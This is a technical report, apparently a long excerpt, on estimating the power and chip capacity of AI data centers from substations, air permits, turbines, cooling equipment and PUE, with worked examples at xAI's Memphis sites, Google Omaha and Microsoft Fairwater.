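xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, offers a rare chance to check an estimate made from a substation's appearance. The utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), published an annotated satellite image in July 2024. It marked an existing substation northeast of the building as 8 MW and the location of a future one to the northwest as 150 MW. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation, to the southeast, of roughly the same size as the northwestern one. The Federation's study inferred that the third could also supply about 150 MW.

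The utility's figures support that inference. According to MLGW (2025), the 150 MW that the site was receiving in May 2025 consisted of 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the first new one. The southeastern substation was under construction to supply the second 150 MW. The Federation's study treats 142 MW as the capacity of the northwestern substation, and takes its difference from the southeastern one's 150 MW as a sign that imagery cannot give exact estimates. A simpler explanation is that TVA had approved 150 MW for the whole site and the old substation supplied 8 MW of it. The 142 MW figure is an allocation of power, and the transformers' rating cannot be inferred from it.

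The conditions for this inference were also unusually good, because the same utility was connecting both substations for the same customer and had labeled one of them. Comparing areas would be much less reliable at an unfamiliar site, where differences in voltage and layout can change a substation's area without changing its capacity.

The old substation probably shows how misleading the capacity of a shared substation can be. In 2024 the Memphis television station WREG reported that MLGW would increase the capacity of a nearby substation to 50 MW to accommodate xAI. If this was the northeastern substation, xAI was receiving less than a fifth of that 50 MW in May 2025.

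A site may also need approval before it can use a finished substation in full. The third substation was in place by October 2025, but MLGW had said that the extra power depended on approval from TVA's board. According to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*, the board authorized up to 150 MW more for xAI in February 2026. That amount matches the pending request for Colossus 1, so the site may have waited about four months to use the substation in full.

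Electricity bills are a useful check on such cases. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* reports that xAI's Memphis bills averaged $4.5 million a month in 2025 and rose in April, when the site appeared to connect fully to its first new substation. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, $4.5 million buys 75 gigawatt-hours a month, an average of about 103 MW. This fits a site with 150 MW of grid power for most of the year better than one with 300 MW.

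### Backup generators in air permits

Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air permit for them. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of generators and the capacity of each. In satellite images, the generators appear as long, thin boxes in regular rows along the data halls, and they lack the fans visible on cooling equipment. Comparing the permit with an image shows how many of the permitted generators the developer has installed.

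Generator capacity is calculated in a similar way to transformer capacity. If a permit lists 72 generators of 3 MW each, their total capacity is 216 MW. If one in every six is a spare, they can support 180 MW. Some permits give the engine's horsepower instead of the generator's electrical output. A 4,000-horsepower engine produces almost 3 MW of mechanical power, which becomes about 2.8 MW of electricity after losses in the generator. Many permits also limit how many hours the engines may run each year to restrict pollution, but this doesn't affect how large a load they can carry.

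Epoch AI finds that developers often size backup generators for the site's peak load, but sometimes install much less backup, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Full backup makes sense for a cloud company or a landlord that has promised customers continuous service, and it has to include cooling because the servers would soon overheat without it. A company that trains models may protect only its stored data, its network and enough cooling to shut down safely. Some sites need no diesel generators because their gas turbines can provide backup once the grid connection is ready.

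A low backup figure is therefore weak evidence of a small site. If a campus has 60 MW of diesel generators beside a substation with a firm capacity of 190 MW, the generators more likely back up part of a larger load than all of a 60 MW load. If it has 216 MW of generators, the two figures support each other. Generator capacity far above what the substation could deliver would suggest that the permit covers buildings the developer has not yet connected.

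Permits can also describe a plan that the developer has dropped. In April 2026 Oracle and its partner replaced all the gas turbines and diesel generators they had planned for Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. An estimate based on the earlier permit applications would wrongly count those turbines and generators.

### Gas turbines and engines as the main supply

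For a site that runs on its own generators, the analyst needs the model as well as the number, because the output of one machine varies a hundredfold. Air permits often name the model. Thomas's survey of on-site plants gives these examples:

| Machine | Output of each | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generac gas engine | 0.45 MW | 813 planned for Meta in El Paso, 366 MW |
| Jenbacher J620 or J624 gas engine | 3.3 or 4.5 MW | 620 engines planned for Stargate Frontier in Texas, 2,580 MW |
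| Solar Titan 130 turbine | 16.5 MW | 8 at Vantage's site in Sterling, Virginia, 132 MW |
| GE TM2500 mobile turbine | 35 MW | Dozens deployed by xAI around Memphis |
| GE LM6000 turbine | About 47 MW | 20 planned for the Goodnight campus in Texas, 933 MW |

These totals are installed capacity, and a site without a grid connection cannot safely use all of it. Data centers typically have one or two more generators than they need, according to Thomas. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the Virginia site gets all its power from its eight turbines. It could rely on 115.5 MW with one turbine in reserve, or 99 MW with two. A contract between the cloud company Nebius and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy guarantees only about 250 MW of the 328 MW installed, or 76%.

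Turbine ratings also assume mild weather. Hot air is thinner, so a turbine takes in less of it and may lose a tenth of its output or more on a very hot day. Those are also the days when the cooling equipment needs the most power. Some permits give only the amount of fuel a turbine may burn, which the analyst can convert to electrical output. A turbine that burns 160 million British thermal units of fuel an hour takes in about 47 MW of heat, and at 35% efficiency it generates about 16.4 MW.

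Temporary turbines caused a larger problem at Colossus 1, which started up in 2024 before the grid could fully supply it. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025), aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35 turbines, which had a combined capacity of 422 MW, while xAI's permit application listed 15. None had a permit at the time. The county health department approved the 15 in July (Wittenberg, *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, 2025).

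The data firm Cleanview identifies the permitted model as the Solar Titan 130. An analyst with only the application would have estimated 15 × 16.5 MW, or about 248 MW. Applying the same rating to all 35 turbines in the photographs would have given 578 MW, 37% too high. The correct total averages about 12 MW per turbine, so many of the temporary turbines must have been smaller than the permanent ones.

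Adding even the correct 422 MW of turbine capacity to the grid supply would have given 572 MW and counted many of the servers twice. By early May 2025 the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), and xAI was starting to remove turbines that had powered the same GPUs until then. The Chamber also listed 150 MW of batteries, which help the site through outages and periods of high demand when its agreement with the utility requires it to use less grid power. The batteries can only return energy they have already taken in, so they don't raise the load the site can sustain.

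By October 2025, 12 turbines remained. Cleanview adds their 198 MW to 300 MW of grid power and puts the site's total power capacity at about 500 MW. That is a reasonable estimate of the supply but probably overstates the load. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that the site uses more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. At 1.3 kW each, 220,000 H100s would need 286 MW. Newer models would need more, but the total is much closer to 300 MW than to 500 MW, which suggests that the turbines are now mostly a reserve. The site's cooling equipment provides a separate check.

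The main power plant for Colossus 2 is across the state border from the servers, in Southaven, Mississippi, so a search confined to Memphis permits and images of the data center would miss it. Mississippi let xAI run portable turbines there for up to a year without air permits. xAI said in January 2026 that it was running 27. The state regulator counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 by July, when the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW.

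Overhead images gave a much better count of xAI's turbines than the company's statement did. Cleanview's satellite images from mid-2026 show nearly 60 turbines across xAI's two sites. This agrees with the total of 58 from adding the regulator's May figure of 46 at Southaven to the 12 left at Colossus 1.

xAI also has a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, with a capacity of about 1,200 MW. Adding these to the temporary ones would give almost 3 GW. But under an agreement with the state, xAI must retire the temporary turbines in stages as the permanent ones start up, and at least 27 of the permanent ones were still under construction in July. For that month, 1,775 MW is the ceiling on what the Southaven plant could supply, before any allowance for spares or hot weather.

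## Estimating capacity from chillers and cooling towers

Cooling equipment usually stands right beside the hall it serves, because long runs of large water pipe are expensive. An analyst can therefore use it to estimate the capacity of a single building. Power sources are harder to match to one building, since a power plant can be in a different state from the servers it feeds, and a substation often allows an estimate only for the whole campus and may supply half a town as well. Cooling equipment is fairly easy to count but harder to rate, because a large fan looks much the same from above whether it removes 3 MW of heat or 7 MW.

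### How each type of equipment removes heat

Equipment that cools with dry air follows a simple equation:

**heat removed = airflow × heat capacity of air × rise in air temperature**

A cubic meter of warm outdoor air absorbs about 1.15 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air warms by 10°C (18°F), fans have to move about 8,700 cubic meters of it per second to remove 100 MW of heat.

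In an *air-cooled chiller*, fans move outdoor air over the coils in which the refrigerant condenses. From above, the chiller is a long box with rows of small fans on top. Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each unit at the Stargate campus in Abilene. More fans move more air, so the number of fans is a good guide to capacity. *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* (Barth, Menberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 53.3 kW of cooling per fan, based on a line fitted to the ratings of 527 models. At that rate, a 24-fan chiller removes about 1.3 MW of heat. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the fans are so small that they can generally be told apart only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimeters.

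A *cooling tower* sprays warm water over a porous filling while a fan pulls air through it. The water loses some heat by warming the air and much more by evaporating. Evaporating one kilogram of water takes about 2,400 kilojoules, enough to warm 240 kilograms of air by 10°C. A tower can therefore remove far more heat than a dry machine with the same fans. Its capacity depends mainly on the volume of the filling and the flow of air, and Barth and colleagues use the tower's footprint as a proxy for both. In their data on 634 models, towers with the fan on top remove 130.5 kW per square meter. Large towers consist of several *cells*, usually with one big fan each. Some towers have their fans at the side or bottom instead, so only a metal grille and some pipes are visible from above.

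A dry cooler can't cool water below the outside air temperature. A cooling tower's limit is the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which is lower when the air is dry. *Chapter 40. Cooling Towers*, from the ASHRAE handbook for heating and cooling engineers, says that air-cooled equipment can economically cool water to within about 20°F of the air temperature, and towers to within 4 or 5°F of the wet-bulb temperature. On a 95°F day with a wet-bulb temperature of 75°F, a dry cooler would therefore supply water at about 115°F and a tower at about 80°F. Unless the servers can use 115°F water, the dry cooler needs a chiller's compressor to make it colder.

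A *dry cooler* pumps water through finned coils and blows outside air over them, with no compressor and no evaporation. An *air-cooled condenser* does the same with refrigerant, and its compressor may be indoors. The heat a dry cooler removes is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the arriving water and the air. With air at 95°F, water arriving at 131°F gives up twice as much heat as water arriving at 113°F. The same machine can therefore have two accurate ratings, one twice the other, and it looks the same in both cases.

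*Water-cooled chillers* are usually indoors, according to the Federation's study, so an analyst has to estimate their capacity from the cooling towers that serve them. If a few are outside, adding their capacity to the towers' would count the same heat twice.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Main limits on capacity | Rating in Barth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Long box with rows of small fans | Number of fans, air temperature | 53.3 kW per fan |
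| Cooling tower, fan on top | Block of cells with one large fan each | Filling, airflow, wet-bulb temperature | 130.5 kW per square meter |
| Cooling tower, fan at side or bottom | Metal grille and pipes | Same as above | 132.6 kW per square meter |
| Dry cooler | Banks of fans over coils, sometimes as large as a tower's | Coil area, airflow, gap between water and air temperature | None |
| Water-cooled chiller | Usually hidden indoors | Size of the chiller and its towers | None; use the towers |

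### Tower tons and chiller tons

American permits and product sheets often rate cooling equipment in tons. One ton of refrigeration is the cooling from melting a short ton of ice over a day, which comes to 12,000 British thermal units (Btu) an hour, or 3.517 kW. A cooling tower ton is larger, at 15,000 Btu an hour, or 4.396 kW, according to the reference site Engineering ToolBox.

A cooling tower ton is 15,000 Btu an hour, compared with 12,000 for a chiller ton, because the tower also has to remove about 3,000 Btu an hour of heat from the chiller's compressor. JMP Blog's *Cooling Tower and Condenser Water Design Part 3* gives the standard rating conditions as 3 gallons of water a minute per ton, entering at 95°F and leaving at 85°F, with a wet-bulb temperature of 78°F. Three gallons of water weigh 25 pounds, so 1,500 pounds pass through in an hour, and cooling each pound by 10°F removes 15,000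 Btu.

The ratio of 1.25 between the two tons holds only for a chiller that moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity. For a chiller that moves six, the ratio is 1 + 1/6, or about 1.17. Airreps (2022), an engineering note, argues that 1.25 is no longer valid.

Some sites have no chiller between the tower and the servers, or bypass it in mild weather. The tower's water then cools the building's water through a heat exchanger, and there is no compressor heat to remove. Towers rated at 100 MW can take 100 MW of heat from such a building. With chillers, they can take about 86 MW from the building if the chillers move six units of heat per unit of electricity, or 80 MW if they move four. Because the chillers are indoors, an analyst who can't rule them out faces an uncertainty of up to 25% from this alone.

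Converting a tower's water flow to megawatts also requires assuming how much the water cools. In an example from a handbook by the tower maker Marley, a process produces 125,000 Btu of heat a minute and uses 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The tower has to cool that water by 15°F, which removes 2.2 MW of heat. The standard conversion assumes 10°F and would give less than 1.5 MW for the same flow. Sources also differ on the standard conditions. *The nominal cooling tower*, a conference paper from the firm Burger Associates, uses a wet-bulb temperature of 70°F instead of 78°F. Cooling water to 85°F is easier at the lower wet-bulb temperature, so a smaller tower could earn the same rating.

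### From fans to IT power

Epoch AI's method starts with classifying the equipment, because it uses different regressions for chillers and towers. The analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor space of each unit. A regression fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements to a capacity per unit. The last step is the formula:

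**IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

At the rating given by Barth and colleagues, 80 chillers with 24 fans each could remove about 102 MW of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, they could serve about 93 MW of IT equipment. Multiplying the IT power by peak PUE gives facility power, which can be compared with the capacity of a substation or utility contract.

Measurement also adds some error. A tower fan 5.5 meters across is 18 pixels wide at a resolution of 30 centimeters and 11 pixels wide at 50 centimeters. An error of one pixel in the diameter changes the estimated fan area by about 11% at 30 centimeters and 19% at 50. For chillers, the analyst only has to count the fans, and missing two out of 24 lowers the estimate by 8%.

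The cooling overhead should be modest. In their guide to cooling systems, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that cooling uses 60 to 80% of a data center's electricity outside the IT equipment. The rest goes to power losses, lighting and offices. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that remainder is 0.04 to 0.08 MW for each megawatt of IT power, so the overhead is roughly 1.04 to 1.08 if all of this heat ends up in the cooled rooms. At a peak PUE of 1.4, it is 1.08 to 1.16. Indoor fans and pumps add a little more. Towers that serve chillers also reject the compressors' heat, so the analyst must allow for it, either in the overhead or before applying it. An air-cooled chiller needs no such allowance, because its rated capacity is the heat it removes from the building.

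### The towers at Google Omaha

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is the best public test of the method, because a state permit lists the flow of water through its cooling towers. Epoch AI's picture of one building shows seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The caption compares the model's estimate of total cooling capacity, 210.5 MW, with a permitted flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At 3 gallons a minute per tower ton, that flow is 48,160 tower tons, or about 212 MW at 4,396 watts per ton. This is less than 1% above the model's estimate.

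The permit, however, covers twice as many towers as the picture shows. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy, gives 144,480 gallons a minute as the total for 14 towers at Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells, and each cell carries 5,160 gallons a minute. The seven towers at one building therefore carry 72,240 gallons a minute, or about 106 MW by the same conversion. The model's estimate of 210.5 MW agrees with the permit if it covers both buildings, but is too high by a factor of two if it covers only the seven towers in the picture.

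The 210 MW cooling capacity is almost certainly the total for both buildings. Epoch AI's entry for the site, *Google Omaha* (2026), lists 79 MW of IT power per building, or 158 MW in total. A cooling capacity of 105 MW per building is compatible with that, while 210 MW per building would be 2.7 times the IT power.

The size of the towers also suggests that each cell has a capacity of 7.5 MW rather than 15 MW. At the 130.5 kW per square meter that Barth and colleagues found, a 7.5 MW cell needs about 58 square meters, a square 7.6 meters on a side, which leaves reasonable room for a 5.5-meter fan. A 15 MW cell would need a square almost 11 meters on a side.

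The generators are a third check. NDEE lists 81 large emergency engines at the two buildings, which together can burn about 590 MW of fuel. At an assumed efficiency of 38%, they would generate about 225 MW. If the two buildings have 158 MW of IT power in total, they would need about 190 MW at Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google. With twice the IT power, they would need about 380 MW, far more than the generators could supply.

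An analyst could easily take the caption literally and credit each 5.5-meter fan with 15 MW instead of 7.5 MW. That would double the estimated number of chips at every site with similar towers.

The same figures give 1.33 MW of cooling per MW of IT power (105 MW divided by 79 MW). This ratio should be below the default peak PUE of 1.2, because cooling capacity should be less than facility power. Spare capacity or compressor heat could explain the excess. If one tower in seven is a spare, the ratio falls to 1.14. If the towers serve chillers whose compressors add the traditional 25% to the heat, it falls to 1.07. Both are ordinary values for the overhead, and both explanations lead to nearly the same IT power.

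### What permits reveal about water

It may seem odd to find water flows in an air permit. Towers lose a fine mist called drift, and when the droplets dry, the minerals dissolved in them become airborne dust. Nebraska limits the drift at the Omaha site to 0.0005% of the flow and the dissolved solids to 3,200 parts per million, and calculates the dust from these limits. An analyst can run the calculation backward if a permit gives the emissions but omits or redacts the flow:

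**water flow = dust emitted / (drift fraction × dissolved solids fraction × density of water)**

For Omaha, the permitted 1.16 pounds of dust an hour gives about 145,000 gallons a minute, which agrees with the stated flow.

The type of permit affects whether the towers it lists are installed or only planned. The Omaha draft is an operating permit, and NDEE left out equipment that was not yet installed. It includes 67 of the larger generators, while the earlier construction permit allowed 136. A construction permit is better evidence of plans. In July 2026 NDEE, now called the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, proposed a revised construction permit that would allow 24 more towers of two cells each (*Westwood Solutions LLC*, named after the company on the permits). If their cells have the same flow as the existing ones, the new towers would add about 363 MW of cooling.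 Some may belong to Building 3, which Epoch AI estimates began operating that June.

Water consumption is much lower than the flow in a permit because most of the water recirculates. At full flow, the 14 Omaha towers would circulate about 76 billion gallons a year. Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water* reports that Google consumed about 732 million gallons in all of Nebraska in 2025, up from 134.7 million in 2023. Evaporating 732 million gallons in a year would remove heat at an average rate of about 210 MW. This figure is useful for estimating a company's combined load in a state, but it can't be assigned to one site. The peak load could be much higher than this yearly average, and any site cooled with dry air would add almost nothing to the figure.

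### How accurate the estimates are

When it launched its database, Epoch AI wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". Its methodology now gives four measures of accuracy, some more encouraging than others:

- Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity can be up to twice or as little as half the model's estimate, depending on the operating point, meaning the temperatures and airflow at which the equipment runs.
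- In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect.
- Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.
- It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

The factor of 1.4 is the best one to use for a new site. For an estimate of 100 MW, it gives a range of about 71 to 140 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value is outside that range. The narrower range of 77% to 118% is less reliable for new sites because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, and a model usually fits the cases used to adjust it better than new ones. The largest error was greater before the tuning. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates.

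Barth and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they compared their regression estimates with known capacities before making any adjustment. At a research campus in Karlsruhe, Germany, their regressions overestimated the combined capacity of 36 air-cooled chillers by 7.7%. The absolute errors for individual chillers added up to 18.5% of the total. For chillers above 400 kW, every estimate was within 25% of the known capacity.

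Estimates for towers were much less accurate. For 596 towers in Manhattan, the combined capacity came out 23% too high, and the individual errors added up to 48% of the total. The regression generally overestimated towers above 16 MW, and a two-cell tower at Omaha is close to that, at about 15 MW. This is a good reason to trust an estimate from air-cooled chillers more than one from towers, at least until a permit lists the flow rate.

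In both places, nearly all the error came from estimating a unit's rated capacity from its appearance. The study's image-recognition software got the total number of chiller fans and the total area of the cooling towers right to within 1%, though it used aerial photographs with a resolution of 9 to 15 centimeters, which are sharper than commercial satellite images.

That kind of error matters more for a data center than for a city. In Manhattan, the uncertainty was 51% for an average building but less than 2% for the whole borough, because the errors for thousands of different machines largely canceled out. A data center may have 80 copies of the same chiller. If the regression overestimates that chiller's capacity by 20%, the total for all 80 is also 20% too high, and counting more of them doesn't reduce the error. Identifying the make and model, from a permit or a photograph taken on the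 ground, would remove most of it.

### Microsoft Fairwater and the wrong type of fan

Epoch AI's largest published mistake came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Its cooling tower model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which Epoch AI considered unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the machines it had treated as cooling towers were air-cooled condensers.

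A rough calculation shows why the error was so large. A 5.5-meter fan drawing air over dry coils at 10 meters a second moves about 240 cubic meters a second, which carries away about 2.7 MW if the air warms by only 10°C. A tower cell at Omaha with a fan of the same size removes about 7.6 MW because most of the heat leaves as water vapor. Mistaking dry coils for a tower would therefore inflate the estimate almost threefold, even if the count and measurements were perfect.

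Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power. That is about 440 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, so the 1.5 GW result was three to four times too high. The entry no longer uses the cooling model and relies on company disclosures, regulatory filings, chip data and satellite images. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) had put each building at about a gigawatt but warned that these estimates were more speculative than Epoch's others.

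Views from the side can prevent such mistakes. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) does use the cooling model, together with drone images, to estimate 636 MW of IT power at Fairwater's sister site near Atlanta. Vapor plumes on a cool day and freshwater supply pipes are also signs of a cooling tower, since a dry cooler has neither.

The Wisconsin site also has cooling equipment that is nearly invisible from above. SynMax, a firm that sells monitoring of industrial sites, flew a drone over the site in August 2026. *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (SynMax, 2026) describes one hall with a large array of fans and a longer one with cooling units mounted on its sides. A count from satellite images would probably miss the second hall's cooling altogether. This might not matter much for a chip estimate, because the second hall is probably the long, single-story, air-cooled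 building that Lockwood describes in notes on the site's hardware, which houses storage and ordinary processors separately from the GPUs.

Even with a correct identification, estimates of the site's size differ. SynMax cites capacities of 72 MW and 42 MW for the two halls. The total of 114 MW is less than a third of Epoch AI's 369 MW. The two sources may be measuring different things, and an analyst would need to find out what each figure covers before using either as a check on the cooling.

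### Buildings with no visible fans

Epoch AI's model doesn't cover standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. The formula would give such a building an IT power of zero, even though it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. The estimate has to come from substations, generators or filings instead. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as AI racks draw more power, so the gap in coverage may shrink for new buildings but remain for existing ones.

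Barth and colleagues could not detect cooling units that were under roofs, on the sides of buildings, or fitted with fans of a different shape. A building connected to a district cooling network may have no cooling equipment of its own, and one cooled with lake water may have no towers. The researchers therefore treat their totals as minimums. An analyst checking a declaration should do the same if a site has halls with no visible cooling nearby, because a minimum estimate can't show that the declared number of chips is too high.

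### Spare and mixed equipment

Counting spare units, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. Many data centers install one more chiller than they need, and Barth and colleagues found no way to tell active units from backups in an image. As with transformers, the analyst should exclude spares from the count.

If one of five chillers is a spare, counting all five overstates the usable capacity by 25%. Large AI sites may have hundreds of chillers, but they often divide them into separate groups, each with its own spare, so this error doesn't disappear as the site grows. A site with 80 chillers in 16 groups of five would have 16 spares. Gaps between rows or separate pipes often show where one group ends.

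Unfinished equipment is easier to recognize. Epoch AI noted that three of Building 2's towers at Omaha were in place in July 2024. At the permitted flow, they account for about 45 MW of the eventual 106 MW. In October 2025, only two of Building 3's towers had fans. A cell shouldn't count toward current capacity until its fan is in place.

Several of these problems apply to Colossus 1, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. According to the Federation's study, Epoch AI's calculations for the site range from about 200 to 500 MW. The capacities of the towers and chillers add up if they serve different halls, but much of the chillers' capacity duplicates that of the towers if the chillers only take over when the towers can't provide enough cooling. Fan speed also affects capacity and can't be determined from a still image.

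This range is consistent with the published 300 MW for the site, as the Federation says, but equally with Cleanview's figure of about 500 MW for the total supply. At 1.3 kW per H100, it corresponds to 154,000 to 385,000 chips. The cooling equipment is therefore enough to rule out a site of 50 MW or a gigawatt, but not enough to determine whether the turbines are a reserve or part of the regular supply. The most useful evidence for that would be a piping diagram showing which halls each group of towers and chillers serves.

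## From facility power to computing power: power usage effectiveness and other overheads

Analysts can estimate facility power from a utility contract, a substation or a power plant, and cooling capacity from chillers and cooling towers. Both figures are larger than IT power, but by different amounts, so converting each to IT power takes a different divisor. A facility with 200 MW of power has about 167 MW available for computing equipment at a peak PUE of 1.2, and about 143 MW at 1.4. The H100 cluster that Patel and colleagues describe needs 1.39 kW of IT power per chip, so the facility could supply about 120,000 H100s at a peak PUE of 1.2 and about 103,000 at 1.4.

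### Why the published average is the wrong ratio

The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced PUE in 2007 to measure efficiency. Operators usually publish it as a yearly average, which suits that purpose but not sizing a site, because the site's power supply has to run both the servers and the cooling on the hottest afternoon of the year.

Suppose a site's servers draw a steady 100 MW. For nine months of the year its PUE is 1.05 and the whole site draws 105 MW. For the three summer months its PUE is 1.25 and the site draws 125 MW. The average draw over the year is 110 MW, so the operator publishes a PUE of 1.10, but the site needs a 125 MW connection. An analyst who divided the connection size by the published PUE would get 114 MW of IT power, which is 14% too high. Dividing by the summer PUE of 1.25 gives the correct 100 MW.

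Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists PUE by campus and quarter. At Storey County, Nevada, PUE was 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025, 1.16 in the second, 1.22 in the third and 1.11 in the fourth, and 1.14 for the full year. The third-quarter figure averages hot afternoons with cool desert nights, so PUE in the worst hour was probably higher than 1.22.

Liquid-cooled AI sites have the same problem. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) simulates a highly efficient site in Virginia and in Texas. The yearly PUE stays below 1.05, but the hourly PUE often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. These periods often last 5 to 12 hours a day over several months, so an operator can't treat them as rare exceptions.

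Dividing a site's yearly energy use by its yearly PUE gives the energy used by its computers. A site that uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year draws 100 MW on average, and at a yearly PUE of 1.1 its computers draw 91 MW on average. For a single meter reading, the analyst needs the PUE at that time of year. If a site with a winter PUE of 1.05 draws 100 MW on a January night, its computers are drawing about 95 MW. Dividing by a summer peak PUE of 1.25 would give only 80 MW.

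### Default values and where they come from

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence of a significantly different value. It supports these defaults with three figures. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, reported an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. SemiAnalysis used 1.35 for a typical colocation data center, whose owner rents space and power to other companies. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025.

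The defaults are therefore judgments rather than measured peaks. The figure of 1.4 is slightly below Uptime's average of 1.44, although a peak should be above an average. The lower figure makes sense only if AI sites are more efficient than the typical large data center.

Newer surveys suggest that larger data centers tend to have lower PUE. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average annual PUE of 1.52, but 1.45 for the largest data center that each respondent's organization runs. Recent buildings routinely achieve 1.3 or better where the climate and design allow cooling with fresh air or evaporation. The 1.52 average gives every site equal weight, regardless of size. Weighted by capacity, the average falls to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). The weighted average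 is the better comparison for an AI campus, and it is compatible with a peak PUE of 1.4.

A PUE of 1.4 is probably too high for new liquid-cooled halls. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles* gives a PUE of about 1.10 for integrated liquid-cooled facilities, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs. The 1.10 isn't a peak figure, but the peak in hot weather could still be well below 1.4.

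The hyperscaler default can also be too high. Google's Omaha site, whose cooling towers provided the best public test of Epoch AI's cooling model, had a yearly PUE of 1.05 in 2025 and 1.04 in the summer quarter. If its peak PUE is 1.1 rather than the default 1.2, 158 MW of IT power needs about 174 MW of facility power rather than 190 MW. Applying the default to a 190 MW supply would therefore underestimate the possible IT power by about 14 MW.

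Government efficiency targets can help estimate PUE where operators publish nothing. A July 2024 Chinese government plan called for a PUE of no more than 1.25 at new large data centers by the end of 2025, and 1.2 at projects in the national computing hubs. These are yearly figures, so a site that just meets its target would normally have a higher peak PUE. Compliance is also uncertain. Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, found that 78% of the Chinese data centers in Uptime's survey had a PUE below 1.5, the highest share of any region, but many of those would still miss a 1.25 target. In the Middle East and Africa, only 27% were below 1.5. The survey covers at most 14% of the data centers in any region, and most of them are not AI sites.

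### Weather and water

Hot air removes less heat from a dry cooler's coils, so the fans have to run faster, and fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, as *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) notes. A fan that runs 25% faster uses almost twice the power. If the fans can't keep the water cool enough, the site also has to run compressors, which use much more power.

Evaporative cooling uses less power at peak than dry cooling. Ren and colleagues cite a comparison that Google gave the European Commission in April 2026. In a Central European climate, a highly optimized dry system with compressors for hot periods has a peak PUE of 1.35, while evaporative cooling lowers it to 1.10. With 200 MW of facility power, the dry site would have 148 MW for computing and the evaporative site would have 182 MW, enough for 23% more chips.

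Google's comparison may be unusually favorable to water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) puts the usual saving at 25 to 35% of peak cooling power in summer. Even if cooling accounted for all the overhead at a peak PUE of 1.35, a 35% saving would lower the PUE only to about 1.23. Visible cooling towers are good reason to choose a PUE below the default for dry cooling, but not to assume 1.10 without further evidence.

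| Peak PUE | IT power from 200 MW | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 182 MW | Google, evaporative cooling in Central Europe |
| 1.18 | 169 MW | Ren and colleagues, dry cooling with compressors in Texas; optimistic by their own account |
| 1.2 | 167 MW | Epoch AI, default for hyperscalers |
| 1.35 | 148 MW | Google, dry cooling with compressors in Central Europe |
| 1.4 | 143 MW | Epoch AI, default for other operators |

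Climate alone is a poor guide to a data center's PUE. Google's Henderson campus is in a much hotter part of Nevada than its Storey County campus, but Henderson's PUE in the third quarter of 2025 was lower, at 1.12 compared with 1.22. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to Henderson's use of evaporative cooling, since Storey County cools only with air.

### Warm water and hotter chips

Water entering the building's cooling loop at 45°C (113°F) can cool the latest GPUs, according to ASHRAE. A dry cooler can supply water at about that temperature on a 35°C (95°F) day, so a site using water this warm can run without compressors for most or all of the year, though it still needs some evaporative cooling in extreme heat.

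Electronics waste more power when they run hotter, so warmer coolant raises a server's power use. PUE does not show this increase as overhead because the extra power counts as IT power. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) uses measurements from a GPU server that was training a model with coolant at 24, 39 and 47°C. The server's power rose by about 0.28% of its 20°C level for each degree, so raising the coolant from 20 to 45°C would add about 7%.

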